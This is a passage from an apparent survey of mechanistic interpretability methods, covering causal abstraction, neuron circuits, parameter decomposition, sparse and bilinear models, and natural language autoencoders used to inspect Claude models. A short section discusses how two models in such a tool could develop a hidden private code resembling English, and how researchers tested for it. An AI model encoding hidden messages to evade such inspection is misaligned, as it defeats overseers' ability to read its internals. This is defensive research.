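The simulation assumes that networks with different random seeds vary roughly as animals do, and Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. They also tried only a few mappings, so the true transform class may be stricter than any of them. Single neurons in different animals often have similar tuning, but a linear mapping does not have to preserve this similarity. Thobani and colleagues expect the best mapping to lie between Zippering and soft matching.

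A more serious limitation is that separating brain areas is easier than separating mechanisms. V1 and V4 carry different information, so a mapping can distinguish them without being sensitive to how either one computes. Two models might carry the same features at the same stage but compute them by different steps. A harder test, like that of Han, Poggio and Cheung, is whether a comparison identifies the right network when the experimenters know which one it is. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that alignment rankings distinguish poorly between models, and proposes comparing how each brain region relates to all the others.

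The simulation shows that two networks with the same equation can look different if a researcher compares them at the wrong point. Someone who saw only the outputs and the linear fits might conclude that the networks had learned different things.

### Causal abstraction

All these mappings are fitted to observed activity. In an artificial network, the researcher can also change a value and observe the effect. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses such interventions to compare networks with different seeds and architectures. It transfers the value of a variable, such as the number of items in a counting task, from one network to another.

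*Causal abstraction* applies the same idea to an explanation. The explainer is now a high-level algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, to guard against plausible stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. A mapping says which parts of the network hold each of the algorithm's variables. The explanation is correct if every intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

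$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

The function τ maps the values of the network $\mathcal{L}$ to those of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and ω maps an intervention *i* on $\mathcal{L}$ to one on $\mathcal{H}$.

The hand-built network for (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*) satisfies this condition. The algorithm first computes *P* = *a* XOR *b* and *Q* = *c* XOR *d*, and then *P* AND *Q*. The mapping reads *P* from the neurons *e* and *f*, and *Q* from *g* and *h*. The earlier test, which set *e* to 0 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), has the same effect as copying *e* and *f* from a run on (1, 1, 1, −1), where *P* is false. The network's output falls to 0, and making *P* false in the algorithm also makes the algorithm's output false. The network and the algorithm agree in this way for every pair of inputs.

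Such a swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In trained networks, a variable rarely corresponds to its own separate set of neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore transforms the activation vector *h* with a reversible function φ, assigns some entries of φ(*h*) to each variable, swaps those entries between two runs and transforms the result back. It trains φ to make the network's output match the algorithm's. In the original version, φ could only rotate or reflect the vector, so it was linear.

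The choice of φ matters because a flexible mapping can attribute a step to the network that the network never takes. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Their alternative circuit checks the first pair, then computes the final answer in one step from all four objects, without separately checking the second pair. Whether the second pair matches can still be inferred from the circuit's two values, because its status is the same as the first pair's if the final answer is yes and the opposite if it is no. A mapping can therefore include "the second pair matches" as one of the circuit's variables.

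The interventions show how artificial this is. To make "the first pair matches" false without changing the second variable, a researcher has to fix one value and also replace the rule that produces the final answer, whereas in the XOR network it was enough to copy two numbers.

### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the mapping φ, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that different inputs always produce different activation vectors at every layer. It further assumes that at each layer, every possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.

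In the proof, the mapping in effect runs the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result. The mapping recodes the activation vectors so that each entry identifies the whole input. Swapping entries between two runs then usually gives a combination that no single input produces. This combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer. The reverse transformation can send it to an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer.

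Such a mapping might exist but be impossible to train, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could train one. Their first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and learned to compare two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of four numbers. With linear mappings, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate variables were easiest to find in earlier layers. With a ten-layer reversible network as φ, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex mappings also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

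They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task in which a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse, and picks the answer accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but flexible mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. With linear mappings, the alignment's accuracy was nearly perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

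Two results show the limits of this flexibility. Accuracy was low when the test texts used names that hadn't appeared in the mapping's training data. Accuracy also stayed at about 50% in the trained network for one pairs-task algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. The reversible network could fit this algorithm to 1,000 examples with over 99% accuracy, but reached no more than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think that φ had too little capacity for the complicated function that the proof requires.

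The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that a network encodes in another way, but without that limit, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Even linear mappings may have learned part of the task themselves, since their scores sometimes exceeded the language model's own accuracy on it.

### Many explanations of one small network

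Explanations can be ambiguous even without a flexible mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to check every candidate explanation. They used no trained mappings, only groups of neurons and ranges of activation that stand for 0 or 1.

They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in ways consistent with its activity, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, and found 159 places in the network whose behavior under interchange interventions perfectly matched the algorithm's, including some for each algorithm.

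A neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts any activation above ½ as true, the neuron computes OR, but with a threshold of 1½ it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but if several neurons each have several possible readings, there can still be hundreds of combinations.

The number of explanations also increased with the size of the network.

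| Explanations found (median) | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreted circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Placements of an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The count fell as the number of logic gates a network had to learn at once rose to four, but didn't change significantly (in the statistical sense) beyond that. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

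These experiments may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation can fail, and the drop with several tasks suggests that harder requirements eliminate some candidates. Still, choosing the simplest explanation left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. The problem is more serious for a mechanistic claim, because two of these explanations can attribute different steps to the network.

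### Which mappings to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, ordinary objects implement all sorts of computations. Other philosophers, such as David Chalmers, replied that the mapping must also preserve causes and effects. The new theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself.

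Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, since a researcher could, at least in principle, use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains something. Besides explaining the behaviour they have already observed, people usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a good mapping should help them do so.

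One example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child checks whether the two items in each pair are the same and then compares the results, the ability should extend to pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the ability doesn't extend, the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. The experiment with unfamiliar names applies much the same test to a language model, and the flexible mapping failed.

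This is a good answer to the theorem, but the test has to be demanding. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that the complicated mappings were hard to train, which is true for the algorithm that copies the first object. But the other algorithms were easy to fit, even to untrained networks, and their mappings worked on new examples of the same kind, so testing on ordinary held-out data would not have exposed them.

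Geiger and colleagues see some justification for starting with linear mappings rather than nonlinear ones. Later layers can easily use linearly encoded information, and variables located with linear mappings have helped to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. These networks memorise a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size, so one line in the activation space can hold several positions, an arrangement that a strictly linear method would miss.

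They expect the right restrictions on the mapping to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. The inter-animal transform class is one such restriction, found from data. Interpretability researchers could do something similar by training several copies of a language model from different seeds and finding the strictest mapping that carries interventions from one copy to another. If an explainer required a more flexible mapping than that, it would be a poor candidate for the mechanism the copies share.

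## Explainers built from the target's own parts

A researcher who builds the explainer from the target's own parts has much less to decide about the mapping. If the explainer is a handful of the layer's own neurons, each one maps to itself. The explainer also keeps the layer's nonlinearity and wiring, so the researcher doesn't have to ask whether a ReLU can stand in for a gate. The explainer still has to be simpler than the target, and researchers have tried to achieve this by switching off most of a layer's neurons, splitting its weights into simpler pieces, and training new models whose weights are easier to read.

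### Keeping the most active neurons

The simplest explainer in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work is a gated layer with most of its neurons switched off. For each token, they keep the *k* largest activations (*k* is between 32 and 128) and set the rest to zero. The remaining neurons write to the output through the layer's own matrix *W*_down. They again count each neuron as two units, with one input direction for positive activations and another for negative ones.

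This works badly without further training. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the pruned layers predicted the true outputs worse than a constant guess would have. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a matrix for each layer to correct the pruned output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\, y$$

Because the correction is linear, it amounts to giving each neuron a new output vector. The neuron's filters and gate stay as they were.

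When the corrected neurons replaced the MLP layers, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, and this held across several models. But the corrected neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly on the model's final predictions and didn't adjust the published transcoders in the same way, so the extra training may explain some of the corrected neurons' advantage.

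### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder vector matches one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's output direction, both with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close are far beyond chance. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a layer has 20,480 such input directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

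In most of the 13 published transcoders examined for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the neuron features formed a distinct cluster. These features were a minority but were active over ten times as often as the others. The table shows the results for Gemma 3.

| Model size | Share of features, one late layer | Share of activations, one late layer | Share of activations, average of later half |
|---|---|---|---|
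| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The first two columns of percentages come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and doesn't rise steadily with model size. For the other models, the average ranged from 14% in the smallest Qwen model to 55% in the largest. Neuron features make up more of the dictionary in larger models partly because those models have more neurons, while the transcoders all have 262,144 features.

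Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested which features reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. They counted a feature as stable if the second transcoder had one with a closely matching encoder and decoder. A TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features had 9,800 stable ones, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Making it about 32 times as wide, with a million features, raised the number of stable features to only 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features.

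JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the stable features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these unmatched features. They may be real combinations of neurons, or the training method may tend to produce the same artefacts each time. Either way, the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer is too strong.

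The Jacobian results are more favourable to neurons. One can calculate the Jacobian alignment for one group of features at a time. In the Gemma layer where the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. A feature that correctly combined several neurons should also have raised the score. But this measure covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether larger interventions on the features had the predicted effects.

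Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the false shortcut that a CLT learned in the XOR network, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Taking neurons directly from the target also avoids a problem with training new ones. Even with the right equation, a trained explainer can closely imitate the target's output without recovering all of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated layers to imitate one of Gemma's. A layer of the same width left only 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, but it matched only 72.6% of the original neurons. A layer half as wide matched 28.2%, and one a quarter as wide matched 6.3%.

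### Circuits made of neurons

In earlier circuit studies, neurons seemed to be poor units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this was partly because the studies used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of its hidden neurons. The nonlinearity acts separately on each hidden neuron but not on each output entry, so the model is more likely to use hidden neurons as units. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

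Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" above "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, then kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, preserved nearly the whole gap, and setting those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were about as sparse.

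The ranking method simplifies the gated layer by holding the nonlinear part of each gate at its value on the prompt and splitting the credit equally between any two numbers that are multiplied together. The method could therefore misjudge a neuron's importance, but Arora and colleagues ran the final test on the unmodified model.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that earlier researchers had found in a different model using CLTs. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals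 of other states. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the model looks up the state before the capital, but the description covers fewer than a tenth of the important neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

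Neurons have a practical advantage too, because researchers can edit them in the model's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 41 neurons linked to apology and distress in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which tends to express distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They multiplied the neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations with high distress scores fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

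### When a concept is spread over many neurons

The main objection to using neurons is that a network may spread each concept over many of them. Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The concepts' directions may overlap, which is called superposition, or they may be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the neurons. In both cases each neuron responds to several concepts.

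Everything an MLP layer computes passes through its neurons, so some set of neurons always suffices. A successful neuron circuit therefore doesn't refute this objection. The relevant questions are how few neurons are needed and whether each has a clear role. Some computations need few neurons. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%.

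Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in a transcoder and found 87 features that write to the relevant part of the layer's output. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 that closely resembled the addition neurons cut accuracy to 75%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 did much more damage than removing the 63, which suggests the 24 matter when the others are missing.

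Transcoders have an advantage over neurons on rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs with Gemma Scope's features and for none with neurons. However, the figure was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder for a Qwen model and 21.7% for one with nested groups of features, so the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Neurons reached 20.1% in a Gemma 4 model that divides its MLP layers into many small expert networks and so has many more neurons. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in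 all eight models tested.

Neurons also seem to be worse units in early layers. In the first half of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, neuron features accounted for only 22% of transcoder activations, compared with 53% in the second half. When 10 to 100 units were active, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher *replacement scores* than pruned neurons, meaning that more of the attribution graph ran through features rather than error terms. TopK transcoders didn't have this advantage.

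A neuron can also have one meaning when it is very active and several when it is less active. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked a language model to match pieces of text to the units they activate. For the strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features, but over the whole range of activations it did worse with neurons. For example, Gemma translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red.

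The objection is therefore partly right. Single neurons are often good units in later layers, especially when strongly active, but concepts such as "red" seem to need combinations of neurons. A researcher can look for these combinations while keeping the layer's equation.

### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights of a network and leaves its nonlinearities alone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

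$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term *U_cV_c*ᵀ is a *subcomponent*, which measures the input along the direction *V_c* and writes the result along *U_c*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent overlapping concepts. The matrix Δ contains whatever they miss, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights. Switching off some of these parts still leaves a valid set of weights for the original architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a major advantage over transcoders, which may learn computations that the original architecture couldn't represent.

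There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method selects for sums in which each input needs only a few subcomponents. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an early version that used gradients to pick the most important components for an input, then ran the network again with only those.

An artificial decomposition can pass that test. Suppose a matrix leaves two-dimensional vectors unchanged, and its inputs are the seven days of the week, evenly spaced on a circle. Two subcomponents, one for each axis, describe the matrix correctly. But one could also use seven subcomponents, each of which reads and writes along the direction of one day. When the input is Tuesday, the Tuesday subcomponent alone gives the right output, so this version seems simpler. But switching on the other six as well makes the output 3.5 times as large as it should be.

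Bushnaq and colleagues rule out such lookup tables by requiring that the model give the same output whichever unimportant subcomponents are switched on. A separate network examines the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between *g* and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0. The full loss has five terms:

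$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how much the altered weights change the model's next-token probabilities. For the random term, training draws each *m* at random. For the adversarial term, it searches for the values of *m* that change these probabilities the most. The importance term sums *gᵖ* over all subcomponents and tokens, where *p* is a positive constant, so that few subcomponents count as important. The last term keeps Δ small.

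The frequency term prevents one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. It multiplies each *gᵖ* by

$$\log_2\left(1 + \text{total of } g^p \text{ for that subcomponent over the batch}\right)$$

Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs and has an importance of 1 on eight tokens, four for each job. Its frequency penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two subcomponents, one for each job, lowers the total penalty to 8 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, and leaves the importance term at 8. Splitting a single job into narrow pieces would also lower the frequency penalty, but the first two terms prevent that if the pieces interfere with one another, as in the example of the days.

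### What the decomposition finds in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and ungated MLP layers. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

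| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An explanation that uses only the important subcomponents therefore loses much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition also has a robustness problem, because switching on some supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the right combination can ruin the output. After 20 steps of searching for such combinations, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit random interference between parts of the model that have little to do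 with the input, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Replacing the MLP layers with subcomponents degraded the network's predictions less than replacing them with equally sparse transcoders, but subcomponents had no clear advantage when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods on the same objectives. A more distinctive result is that the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available rose eightfold. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, as one would expect if wider transcoders split features into narrower ones.

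The subcomponents also captured computations that are spread over several native parts. Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that acts across several heads and makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour across those heads. Studying each head separately would have split this one mechanism into several.

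An editing experiment was less impressive. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had more side effects than the edit across ordinary text but fewer on nearby tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose an easy case.

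An explainer that keeps the target's nonlinearities doesn't necessarily explain them. A subcomponent describes what one matrix reads and writes, but many subcomponents feed into each neuron's activation function, and how they interact there remains largely unexplained. The circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues trace show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them. The network that assigns importance to subcomponents is itself a transformer that nobody has explained. A researcher can therefore know what a subcomponent does without knowing the rule that determines when the model depends on it.

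### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model to have readable parts instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

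Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects both single and double opening quotation marks, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

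Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is good evidence that the circuit correctly describes how the sparse model does the task, but weaker evidence that ordinary models do it the same way, since other mechanisms might also fail on long lists.

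Some concepts remain spread over several units even in these models, especially in harder tasks. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role, which isn't true of ordinary models.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment with colons and line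 breaks had a weaker effect.

With bridges, however, the sparse model is again a separate explainer fitted to a target. Its weights differ from the target's, and each bridge is a trained mapping with its own sparsity rule, much like an SAE. The successful edits show that the two models share some information at the same stage, but not that the target computes it through the same connections as the sparse model.

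### Bilinear layers

A *bilinear layer* is a gated layer without the curved function φ, so each neuron simply multiplies the outputs of its two filters:

$$y = W_{\text{down}} \left( W_{\text{gate}}\, x \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x \right)$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, take advantage of the fact that every output is now a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any direction in the output, a symmetric matrix *Q* contains the weight of each pair. Standard linear algebra then turns the output along that direction into a sum of squares:

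$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The vectors *vᵢ* are the eigenvectors of *Q*, and λ*ᵢ* are its eigenvalues. For a single neuron that computes *gu* with perpendicular filters of equal length, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the filters, as in the earlier formula for a product. For a whole layer, the eigenvectors combine many neurons, so they don't depend on any one neuron having a clear meaning. They come directly from the weights, without training data or a sparsity penalty.

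This choice of units still involves an assumption, because the eigenvectors for one output direction are perpendicular to one another and so can't all match concepts whose directions overlap. In networks that classify handwritten digits, though, the most important eigenvectors were fairly consistent between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and a few for each digit were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

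Bilinear layers reduce capability much less than sparse weights do. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers did slightly worse than SwiGLU layers in language models trained on the same amount of text, and equally well when training time was the same. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers whose attention layers are also built from products perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. But *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that widely used models have gated layers with a nonlinear function, for which no such exact description exists. Researchers who want a bilinear model have to train one from scratch.

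Pearce and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested their method on an interpretability challenge with a known answer. The challenge's network had learned to label images by comparing them with a hidden picture of the digit 1, answering "true" if an image resembled either the picture or its negative. The method couldn't analyse that network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. A single eigenvector revealed the hidden picture, and squaring an image's match with it gave the same answer for the picture and its negative. This recovers the labelling rule, but it describes how the new network computes its answers, and the original may have computed them differently.

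## Language models used as explainers

Transcoders, SAEs and encoding models output numbers, and someone then has to work out what their units mean. A language model can instead take an activation vector as input and describe it in English. Such an explainer doesn't imitate the target's layers, so it can't stand in for them in a replacement model. Yet it often has exactly the target's functional form, because researchers usually make it by retraining a copy of the target. The two models still don't perform the same steps, because the copy uses its layers to describe a vector rather than to predict the next token as the target does.

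### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic has used to examine its Claude models before release. An NLA resembles an SAE, but it uses a short English text instead of a list of feature activations. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target.

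First, the target processes some ordinary text, and the researchers record its activation vector *h* at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through. The *activation verbaliser* then receives a fixed prompt in which *h*, suitably scaled, replaces the vector for one token. It writes four or five short snippets, *z*, about what *h* contains. The *activation reconstructor*, a copy of the target that stops at the same layer, receives only *z*. A trained linear map plus a constant converts its last activation vector into a guess at *h*, written AR(*z*). Training reduces the average of

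$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those with smaller errors more likely.

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise pieces of text by listing what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. They train the verbaliser to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to this starting style.

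The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage alone. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

### What a good reconstruction shows

A high score shows that the text contains enough information for this reconstructor to come close to the activation, but the text isn't necessarily a good description. Suppose the verbaliser repeated the target's input word for word. The reconstructor has the target's early layers, so it could compute nearly the same activation from those words, and nobody would learn anything about the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting descriptions to under 500 tokens and using longer inputs, though the descriptions still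 sometimes quote the input.

The two models could also develop a private code that looks like English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their snippets. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the language model Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. All test scores rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, and less helpful for working out when a book was written.

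### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score tests whether a description is sufficient to recover an activation, but not whether it is faithful. They imagine an NLA saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The part about softening bad news explains what the state does. Replacing that part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

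Their argument starts from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Researchers who call a CLT faithful because its outputs match the target's are using a behavioural criterion, which supports only conclusions that behaviour can distinguish. The CLT for the XOR network met this criterion even though it skipped a step. An NLA is scored on its reconstructed vector, so two descriptions that lead to the same vector get the same score, even if only one is true.

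Šekrst and Geld prefer to test explanations by intervention. For example, researchers tested whether a Claude model answers the earlier question about Dallas by first identifying Texas. They replaced a CLT's Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have exposed a wrong explanation.

This argument is right about what the score measures, but Šekrst and Geld overstate it when they call the score "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part. If activations differ systematically depending on whether the model is about to soften bad news, a true statement about softening should help the reconstructor. They accept in a footnote that explanatory words can change the reconstruction. In practice, though, the score seems to reward true statements only weakly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions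 hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training.

### The developers' evidence

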